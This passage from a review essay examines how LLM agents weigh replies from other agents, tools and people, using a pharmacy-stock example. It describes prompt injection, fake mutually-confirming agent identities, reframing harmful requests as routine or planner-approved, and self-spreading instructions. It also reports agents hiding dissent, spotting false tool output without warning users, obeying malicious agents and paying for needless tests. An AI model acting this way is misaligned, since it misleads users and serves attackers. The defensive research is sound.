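Discussion is more likely to help when the agents can check one another's arguments. In the gem problem, a model can check that 175 − 35 is 140 without trusting anyone. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found that in logic puzzles, pressure from a majority suppressed corrections, but sound reasoning drove the accurate changes of mind.

The case for discussion is strongest when each party holds different facts. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely connector types, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it knows about. Averaging their estimates still gives 50%, but exchanging the two facts shows whether the connectors match. In a harder version that also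 involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications to one model gave it in all 60.

Another of their experiments closely resembles a verification query. One agent knows an error code, and another has a manual listing 16 or 64 codes and whether each requires a repair. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, two Qwen models produced these results:

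| What the agents exchange | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Only their probability estimates | 52 |
| As much of the manual as fits | 74 |
| Facts, in a discussion | 96 and 100 |
| A request for one code, then the reply | 100 |

Asking for the relevant code worked because the agent with the manual then knew what to send. When the researchers compressed the manual to fit in one message, asking first no longer had an advantage. Discussion also did worse on the connector task, with 50 and 53 correct answers out of 60, because the first agent's short message often left out something the other agent needed. These tasks are artificial and have exact answers, but they show that agents can settle some questions by exchanging facts that they couldn't settle by voting.

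Different evidence can help with messier questions too. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 250 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They gave each agent some shared documents and some private ones, then had the agents exchange arguments with citations but no probabilities. Their complete system, which also adjusted the final forecasts for overconfidence, had a 13% lower squared error than the strongest alternative. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every agent read the same documents. An agent planning a discussion should therefore send the models to different sources first.

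However, agents often fail to share what only they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses tasks that agents can solve only by pooling their facts. According to Chu and Shen, groups in the study drawn from 15 models reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

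Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a formula for when a group can recover from a wrong majority. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides this and repeats the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it adopts that answer as its own with probability a. Open dissent makes agents reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this corrects them. When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents with the right answer multiply each round by:

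growth factor = 1 + (1 − c)γ − ca

Their number grows if this is above 1, which happens when c is below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the critical rate is 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16% per round if agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% per round if they hide it 70% of the time.

To estimate c, the researchers compared the answers agents gave the group with the answers they gave when told nobody would see them. Discussion helped less the further c rose above the critical rate, and this pattern was clear on three of four benchmarks and weak on the fourth. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, while telling them to value cohesion increased it. Models that reason before answering voiced their disagreement more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share only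 evidence that supported their own choice. Turning reasoning off in the same models made discussion more useful.

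## How far agents believe what they are told

When the pharmacist says that one box is left, the agent has to decide how much to change its mind. Premise 4 of the argument for asking concerns this decision. An agent that accepts every reply will adopt all of its respondents' mistakes, but it gains nothing by asking if it never accepts a reply.

### What a reply is worth

An agent should change its belief after a reply by as much as the respondent's reliability warrants. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability from evidence, gives the exact amount. It is easiest to apply in log-odds. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has +2.2 and 10% has −2.2. On this scale, a given reply shifts the belief by the same amount whatever the agent believed before.

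Suppose a question has four options, and the respondent is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If B is the correct answer, the respondent names B with probability r. If another option is correct, the respondent names B with probability (1 − r) / 3. Dividing the first number by the second shows how strongly the reply favors B:

shift in the log-odds of B = ln(3r / (1 − r))

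For a respondent who is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9), the shift is ln 27, or +3.3, which raises an agent's confidence in B from 40% to 95%. At r = 0.25 the respondent is only guessing, so the shift is 0. At r = 0.1 the shift is −1.1, because someone who is wrong that often gives evidence against whatever they name, and the agent's confidence should fall from 40% to 18%.

The question "Is it in stock?" has only one wrong answer, so the 3 drops out. An answer from a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time should shift the agent's log-odds by ln 9, or about 2.2, which raises its confidence from 80% to the 97% calculated earlier.

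*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a more general version for respondents whose mistakes are not random. If a respondent with r = 0.9 names B every time they are wrong, hearing "B" from them warrants a shift of 2.2 instead of 3.3. An agent should therefore give less weight to an answer that respondents often give by mistake, even when it comes from a good respondent.

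The agent needs an estimate of r to apply any of this. It can learn one from past outcomes, as BaRe-Mem does, but most of the experiments below describe the source to the model and measure how the model responds.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested three small reasoning models: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they took 800 multiple-choice questions and added a line saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was correct. They sampled each model's answer hundreds of times with and without this hint to measure changes in the probability of an answer, not just whether the answer changed.

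A hint from a given source raised the log-odds of the suggested option by a roughly constant average amount, whether the model had originally given that option a 10% or a 90% probability. A Bayesian's shift would also be constant, but its size would be different. The dog's hint produced an average shift of 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma, and the friend's hint produced nearly the same shifts. The professor's produced 3.9 and 3.4. In one reasoning trace, Qwen wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition." For a Bayesian, Qwen's 2.4 shift for the dog would be right if the dog were correct 79% of the time.

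A model might reasonably take the dog as a joke by a user who knows the answer, so Guo and colleagues also ran a less ambiguous version. They told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor was correct with a stated probability and otherwise chose at random among the wrong options.

| Stated accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.0 | +1.7 |
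| 5% | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| 75% | +2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.4 | +2.1 |

Qwen and Gemma both moved toward the answer of a predictor described as wrong every time. When the predictor was described as 95% accurate, Qwen shifted by almost exactly the right amount, but largely by luck, since it shifted nearly as much at 5%. Gemma believed bad predictors too much and good ones too little. Both models could understand a negative hint. Being told that a professor thought the answer was *not* B lowered B's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Yet when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift toward the hinted answer was still +0.44 in both models.

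Guo and colleagues propose that the models learned this from reward training. Suppose training gives a reward R whenever the model picks the hinted answer, and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the original model's behavior. The best policy then adds R / β to the hinted answer's log-odds, regardless of who gave the hint. With a reward of 1 and a β of 0.6, this adds about 1.7. The researchers trained a tiny model this way on made-up questions, with one informative source and one whose hints carried no information. After training, both sources had a substantial influence on the model, but the informative one had more.

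This shows that reward training can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma, because the researchers had no access to those models' training. All the language models in the study were also small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

### Deference without anyone to please

Larger models pay more attention to the source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6). The researchers added a false claim to questions that each model had answered correctly. The models followed the claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. The researchers did not compare the size of this effect with Bayes' rule, so the result shows that these models respond to reliability, but not that they do so by the right amount.

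The experiment also bears on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. The models gave way to an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than to the user. Telling them that only a private grader would see their answer made little difference to how far they followed the user's mistaken belief. These results seem to count against the usual explanation, that training on human ratings rewards flattery. If deference doesn't depend on having a user to please, an agent can be just as sycophantic toward a pharmacist, a phone bot or another company's agent.

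Models may defer partly because they give too little weight to what they already thought. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that nine models gave their earlier view between 0.20 and 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. At a weight of 0.4, an agent that is 90% sure of one of two answers weighs what it is told as if it were only 71% sure. Guo and colleagues found weights close to 1, but they let their models reason at length before answering, while Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities at the point where the answer begins. The two results may therefore describe different stages.

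Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that disagreement lowers a model's confidence more than it should. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave it another language model's answer and stated accuracy. When that model agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by about the right amount. When it disagreed and Gemma could not see its own first answer, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have. For example, if an agent is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the agent's confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, to 37%, it would switch answers.

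### Falsified search results and reports

Most replies an agent receives come with no indication of how reliable they are. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how 14 models handle such replies when they are wrong. The agents could search the web to answer factual questions, ask a sub-agent (a second language model working for the first) to summarise documents, or run code to solve arithmetic problems. The researchers took each tool's normal result and changed only the part that mattered. For example, in search results about Germany's chancellor, they replaced the current chancellor's name with that of a former one, Olaf Scholz. They also altered a sub-agent's summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to say that the Transformer relied on convolution instead of attention.

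The *adoption rate* is how often the agent repeated the falsehood in its final answer after receiving it. The *override rate* is the adoption rate for questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives averages across the 14 models for the more plausible falsehoods.

| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
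| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Plausibility strongly affected whether agents adopted false answers from search results. When the researchers swapped in the answer to an unrelated question, so that the results gave "11" as the German chancellor, adoption fell to 12.6%. The rate was higher for invented names and impossible numbers, at 36.9%, presumably because an invented name at least looks like an answer.

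Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions. Adoption ranged from 49% to 59% and override from 33% to 40%. These models resisted better than the original 14 did on average, but each model answered every question only once, and the uncertainty is wide. Sonnet 5's override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%. This run didn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

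More capable models aren't always safer. Within the model families that Yang and colleagues tested, larger models generally adopted fewer falsehoods, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the reverse for agents that could consult a specialised classifier. Agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters gave the classifier's answer at least 96% of the time. On one group of cases, the smaller agent lost 12 points of accuracy by not using better alternatives, and the larger agent lost 22 because its alternatives were better.

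### Could the agent have known better?

In more than half of the searches on questions that the models could already answer, they adopted the falsehood in the altered results. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after searching. This override rate is meant to answer the possible objection that an agent should believe search results because it searches when it doesn't trust its own memory.

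A model may be unsure of an answer even when it is right. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two answers, and a search engine that is right 95% of the time returns the other. By Bayes' rule, the search engine's answer is now 68% likely, so the agent should switch, and it will be wrong whenever someone has tampered with the result. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change of mind by the evidence available at the time, not by how it turned out. An agent that makes good use of a reliable source will sometimes let it override a correct answer, so the ideal override rate in an experiment like this is above zero.

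Overrides are harder to justify for facts that never change, since the model has no reason to think its memory is out of date, yet the override rate for these facts was still 54%. In the arithmetic test, agents accepted results with the wrong sign in 15% of runs, although a sign is easy to check. Six models adopted false code output 40% of the time when they had run the code themselves, but only 2% of the time when the user supplied the same number. A code tool deserves more trust than a user's arithmetic, and models without the tool may have been more inclined to redo the sum. Still, the 2% rate shows that the models could have caught nearly all of these errors.

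The objection is much stronger in a task where a sub-agent read a long document and reported to the main agent, which then answered a four-option question without seeing the text. The seven models tested were right 40.3% of the time without a report and 99.2% of the time with a true one. When Yang and colleagues changed one decisive sentence, the agents adopted the false answer 94.7% of the time. This is roughly the correct Bayesian response when the main agent has so little other information and the sub-agent is normally right.

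The pharmacy call is more like this task than like the arithmetic. The agent can't see the shelf, so weighing the reply carefully won't protect it if the pharmacist looked at the wrong box. If the loss would be large, the agent needs a second witness or a record to compare with the first reply.

### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents sometimes repeat a falsehood without warning the user, even after noting a conflict in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before repeating a falsehood. In the arithmetic test, two Qwen reasoning models noted a conflict in 88% and 96% of the cases where they gave the false answer, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite noted a conflict in 27 of the 43 search cases for which a summary of its reasoning was available, but did not warn the user in any of them.

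Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a falsehood came with a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, which included a warning in about half of its search cases. Excluding that model, the figure is 1.5%.

The agents' checking often had no effect on what they did. Kawada and Kellis isolated this gap between judging and acting. They asked models to judge a proposed answer, and in a separate trial gave them that answer as outside evidence while they solved the problem. On logic puzzles, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer in the first trial adopted it in the second 93–100% of the time. When an agent writes "the listing is old, and the bot may only be reading it" in its notes but reports "confirmed in stock", the result is worse for the user than a simple mistake, because the report leaves out the only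 information that could have led the user to call the shop.

### Ignoring a correct reply

Agents can also give too little weight to what they are told. Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others. When another model disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if the first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2% if it was visible. Seeing its answer raised Gemma's confidence even when it received no advice. Agents can normally see their earlier steps, so an agent that has written "the antibiotic is in stock" in its notes may be less likely to believe a pharmacist who says otherwise than an agent that has not written this down.

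*Feedback Friction* (2025) describes a more general resistance to outside feedback in models including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the material and difficulty of the reasoning, but did not find the cause. Changing how they sampled the models' answers helped only modestly.

Models that accept fewer wrong suggestions also tend to reject more correct ones. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models initially got wrong, and had either the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. These corrections made up half of the full set. Across that set, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of the credible source's, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus looks much better on a test of sycophancy, but it also rejected most of the corrections it should have accepted. An agent needs to adopt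 suggestions from credible sources much more often than those from users, and Opus's two rates differ by only 6 points.

### What reduces misplaced trust

A remedy therefore has to lower belief in false replies without lowering belief in true ones. Yang and colleagues measured both, and the table shows their results for web search in percentage points. The figures for instructions are averages over six models, and those for training are ranges over three models.

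| Remedy | Adoption of falsehoods | Accuracy with true results |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to compare results with prior knowledge | −7.8 | −3.3 |
| Instruction to verify conflicting results with more tool calls | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to report conflicts to the user | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Training on successful examples | −6.1 to +12.1 | −11.0 to −1.2 |
| The same, plus examples of resisting falsehoods | −4.5 to +9.7 | −8.9 to −2.2 |
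| Training on pairs that prefer resisting to adopting | −4.8 to −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.2 |
| Training that rewards correct answers | −2.5 to +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.2 |

None of these comes close to solving the problem, since the six models started from an adoption rate of 75.4%. The instruction to verify offers the best balance. It also lowered adoption of false sub-agent reports by 3.8 points, while accuracy with true reports rose by 1.8 points. The instruction to compare lowered adoption of false sub-agent reports by more, 9.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

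The experiment probably understates how much verification can help, because the agent had nobody honest to ask. When it searched again, the researchers falsified the new results in the same way, and when it asked the sub-agent again, it got the same text. In real use, an agent could call the shop's other branch or ask the pharmacist to read out the label.

Labels on the search results had little effect. Yang and colleagues labeled results with a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, or with a reliability rating, and told the agents to take the label into account. The agents adopted 73.7% of the falsehoods when the rating was 0.95 and 71.5% when it was 0.10, although that difference should have almost reversed their view of a result. Ratings in words had a slightly larger effect, with 74.9% adopted under "High" and 70.3% under "Low". Guo and colleagues found similarly flat responses in much smaller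 models.

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Yang and colleagues first found that simple classifiers could distinguish true from false code output almost perfectly using the internal activity of three open models. They then added the average difference between the activity for true and false output to the models' activity. This generally made the models adopt the output less often, but the strongest setting also reduced accuracy when the output was true. At a mild setting, one model, Qwen3-30B, became more accurate with false output and no less accurate with true output. The other two did not improve in the same way.

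Training a model to resist unsupported objections can make it less likely to correct its mistakes when shown evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving evidence. On fact-checking questions, one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave in 32.9 points less often. But when it was wrong and received a note with the evidence, it corrected itself 53.7 points less often. Training it on both skills together largely fixed the problem. It gave in 26.4 points less often and corrected itself no less often than before training. But Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in to begin with, still showed the trade-off on three of four datasets. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviors rely on many of the same parts of the network, and Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion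 by removing a small set of weights.

Letting the model think before it replies takes fewer resources. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured trade-off between abandoning correct answers and fixing wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before replying. If the model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to find its own mistake. An agent that must answer only "book" or "cancel" after a phone call can't reason in writing before it answers.

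At least one current model can judge well how much to trust a partner when the problem is spelled out for it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios that stated how often a partner failed, what each action cost and what the model would learn from it. Each scenario required three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on the partner, test it or take over the work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in between 56.5% and 81.5%.

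The models often erred by being too cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 paid to test its partner in 29 of 32 scenarios where the test cost more than it was worth. In one of these scenarios, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian would hold. On the decisions they compared, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, so an agent can still make bad decisions when it knows exactly how far to trust a respondent.

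## Respondents who lie, impersonate others or slip in instructions

Some respondents want the agent to get the wrong answer. Premise 3 of the argument for asking requires the reply to be honest and to come from the party it seems to come from. This premise can fail in three ways.

| Threat | What it corrupts | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | What the agent believes | A rival shop's agent reports that the pharmacy has sold its last box, hoping to win the order |
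| False identity | Whom the agent thinks it asked | The number on the web page belongs to a fraudster, who confirms the box and asks for a deposit |
| Hidden instruction | What the agent does | The reply confirms the box and adds a line telling the agent to change the delivery address |

A hidden instruction can do harm even when the answer it comes with is true. Lying, impersonation and hidden instructions also need different defences. For example, verifying that the agent has reached the real pharmacy doesn't prevent the pharmacy from lying.

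### Respondents with a stake in the answer

Suppose the rival's agent always reports that the pharmacy is sold out, whatever is on the shelf. Its "no" then carries no information, so the asking agent should keep its 80% estimate that the pharmacy has stock and send the courier. If it treats the rival's agent as an honest respondent that is right 90% of the time, its estimate falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%, and it cancels a trip with an expected result of 10. As with any wrong "no", the asking agent is unlikely to discover the mistake.

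*Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) examined how a language model treats a source with this kind of interest. The model read transcripts of 100 sales calls and judged whether each customer qualified for the deal. In 35 cases the budget or the timeline ruled the deal out. In 31 of those, the sales representative had claimed the opposite, and the model accepted the claim. In one example, the representative said the order fitted the budget and installation would take a day, but company records showed that the order was $1,400 over budget and installation needed three days. The study doesn't prove that the claims caused the model's errors, because the researchers couldn't remove a claim without changing other parts of the transcript.

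Simulated markets add competition between sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as awards they had not won, invented reviews or health scares about competitors. Others inserted text that posed as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses with false awards and reviews. The fake instructions often diverted all the payments made by these two models and by GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues list GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but Microsoft's summary of the same project, also titled *Magentic Marketplace*, describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

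Models in this market also chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. A business that answers at once without checking its stock therefore has an advantage over an honest one that checks first.

AI agents that resist familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 sell coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller and $8 to the buyer. In 1,000 negotiations without special tactics, every deal left both sides better off. When the buyer invented regulations, emergencies or technical limits on what it could pay, the seller sometimes accepted less than $4. A human trader would probably dismiss most of these claims. That may be why safety training, which is based largely on what fools people, doesn't cover them.

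### A lie with the truth within reach

In Yang and colleagues' tests of falsified search results, an agent that searched again found the same falsehood. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) studied an easier situation, in which a single false article competes with many true ones.

The researchers generated four artificial internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, all about invented laws, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. They also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions. Agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial condition, the software placed one false article at the top of the first search results. This article contradicted the true answer with made-up studies, figures or quotations, while the true articles remained available below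 it.

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary search | Accuracy with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition.

The agents hardly searched more when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary search and 6.61 with the false article. In one example, at least four articles put the maximum fine under an invented law at $2.5 million, and the false one put it at $8.7 million. GPT-4o read only the false article and answered with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. In those runs, it already had the evidence but weighed it badly, so more searching would not have been enough.

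People using the same search tool scored 98% with ordinary search and 93% with the false article. Shah and Ozgur use these scores only to show that the questions were answerable. The sample was 50 questions. An annotator answered each one under both conditions, and may have remembered the answer if ordinary search came first.

The agents already had instructions to be sceptical and compare sources, so such a general reminder isn't a sufficient defence. However, all six models were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and current models may do better. The experiment also tested the article only at the top of the list, so it doesn't show how much harm the article would do further down.

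### False identities that confirm one another

A careful agent that doubts a caller will ask someone else to confirm the caller's story. Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The researchers tested an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, acted for different people and exchanged messages. A simulated attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it.

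Many victims complied. One named five of its real contacts and summarised its conversations with them, and another let the attacker add text to its standing instructions. These agents had looked for confirmation, but only from the attacker's other accounts. Three identities controlled by one person count as one source. Some agents did resist, and one noted that agreement among several accounts does not establish anyone's credentials.

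The pharmacy agent could make the same mistake if it calls the number on a fake listing and the person who answers gives it a "head office" number to confirm the information. However official the second call sounded, it would add no independent evidence, because the first respondent supplied the number.

Callers can also impersonate others, so a pharmacy's agent has to decide whether a caller represents the patient. It could ask for the patient's street and compare the answer with its records. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that such a check accepts anyone who knows the detail, so a real service needs authentication, meaning proof of identity that a stranger can't look up.

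### How a reply turns into an instruction

Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when a language model treats text in outside material as an instruction. This can happen because the pharmacy's reply enters the same context as the user's request, and the model has to determine which sentences to follow. Software can label the reply as coming from outside, and training can teach the model to respect the label, but the model could still follow a sentence in the reply. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this "attribution confusion".

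Web pages and emails can also contain slipped-in instructions, but a verification query increases the risk. The respondent can see from the question what the agent is trying to do and tailor an instruction to that task. The reply also arrives just before the agent acts, when it may have an address and a means of payment at hand. And the agent can't protect itself by ignoring the reply, because it needs the answer to decide what to do next.

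*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes in its security model that the user is trustworthy and that no outside information provider is. This is a good rule for deciding whose instructions to follow, since even an honest pharmacist shouldn't be able to change the delivery address. It is too crude for deciding what to believe, because it treats a pharmacist the same as an anonymous web page, and the pharmacist deserves far more weight. An agent therefore needs to judge how reliable each respondent's facts are separately from which actions, if any, that respondent may direct.

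### Do agents obey other agents?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model it tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some of them had refused the same command when it came from a user or a retrieved document. The paper classifies each model only as vulnerable or not, so it shows that the weakness was widespread but not how often a given model would obey.

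In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured rates and found a less uniform pattern. They wrote 30 harmful requests and sent each one three times. In some tests, the model doing the work received the request directly. In others, a planning model first turned the request into steps, and the researchers told the working model in its instructions that the planner had validated and approved the task. They also tried versions that described the same harmful work as routine business.

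| Share of harmful requests complied with | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, sent directly | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Plain request, through the planner | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Routine wording, sent directly | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Routine wording, through the planner | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

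Sending a plain request through another agent raised compliance in two models and lowered it in the other two. Gemini was the safest model when it received plain requests directly, but the second most compliant when they came through the planner. Results from direct requests can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a team.

Compliance fell mainly because planners refused to pass the work on. For requests in routine wording, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner had refused and in 78.6% when the planner had produced steps. The 78.6% may exaggerate the planner's effect, because planners probably refused the most obviously harmful requests and let the innocent-looking ones through. Routine wording was the more consistent danger. In a larger set of 114 scenarios, it raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, while Claude's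 rate hardly changed.

The models in this study had no tools, so the figures measure willingness expressed in text rather than completed actions. The language model that scored the outputs also produced compliance rates 13 to 28 percentage points higher than two alternative judges did. All the judges ranked the conditions in the same order, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates.

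*The Troy Moment* (2026) gave teams of agents programming tasks with a test that no correct solution could pass, and found that the agents typically verified one another's claims before acting on them. But these agents shared a workspace and could inspect the code themselves. An agent that asks a pharmacy what is on its shelf cannot inspect the shelf.

An agent that distrusted every other agent would lose much of the benefit of asking them. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which more trust between agents raised both their success at tasks and their exposure to unauthorised access. It proposes linking each agent's permissions to a trust score that can fall at any time. An agent answering a verification query could have permission only to report a fact. The pharmacy's agent might earn a high score for accurate stock reports without gaining permission to redirect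 a courier.

### How instructions spread between agents

A message with an instruction to pass it on can spread well beyond the first agent. On Microsoft's test platform, an agent received a message with a request for private data and an instruction to forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data and chose the next recipient. It then circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' owners would have paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their activity limits.

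*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas and goals that spread because the agents that adopt them persuade others to do the same. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and the researchers gave one of them a cause to promote. They counted another agent as infected only if it ended up advocating the cause in its own memory file. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more easily than a call for AI systems to dominate humans. The call for domination spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

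Reaching agents further away was harder. Infection rates were low when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to convince the rest. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, keeping only their files. Some ideas survived ten such steps, but many changed as each agent reworded them.

If an infected agent passes an idea to each new agent it meets with probability p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p others. At p = 0.2, for example, each has to meet more than five. So even an idea with a small chance of being passed on at each meeting can spread through a large network where agents talk constantly.

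Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk to be real but currently limited. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The researchers also had to evolve effective messages over many generations, and these worked poorly outside the setting in which they were developed. Microsoft's message worked without such persuasion, perhaps because it asked for a simple action rather than a change of goals.

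Compromised messages are harder to trace when they spread between organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an organisation can receive one from another organisation's agent without being able to see or control the path it took. Stricter filtering could make agents worse at working together, since *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that defences against spread can have this effect.

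### What each defence covers

| Defence | False answer | False identity | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies can't trigger actions | No | No | Yes, for actions the user never requested |
| One model reads, another acts | No | No | Yes, if the reader can pass on only fixed answers |
| Signed identity | No | Yes, if the signature belongs to the real pharmacy | No |
| Call back on a known number | Only if the liar was an impostor | Yes, if the number comes from an independent source | Only if the sender was an impostor |
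| Ask sources with opposed interests | Often, if both know the fact | Partly, since an impostor would have to control both | No |

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* states the principle behind the first defence. Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and outside text can direct the agent only within limits the user has set. In the antibiotic example, software outside the model could fix the delivery address and the maximum payment before the call begins. If a reply then persuaded the model to use a different address, the software would block the change. The agent should still use the pharmacy's answer to choose among permitted actions, so a false "no" would still cancel the trip.

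A stronger defence is to have one model read the reply and another act on it. The first model, which has no tools, fills in a short form with the fields "in stock: yes, no or unknown", "boxes" and "closing time". Ordinary software checks that each entry has an allowed value. The second model decides whether to book the courier and sees only the form, not the reply. An attacker who completely controls the first model can then only choose false values. A free-text field for "other remarks" would again let an attacker send instructions to the second model. Without that field, though, the form has no room for an honest pharmacist's warning that the box is the wrong strength.

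Instructions to the model are easier to add but give weaker guarantees. When Liu and colleagues removed the claim that a planner had approved the task and instead asked the model to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell sharply. Like the warning in *Mind Viruses*, this change makes the model less likely to comply but doesn't rule out compliance.

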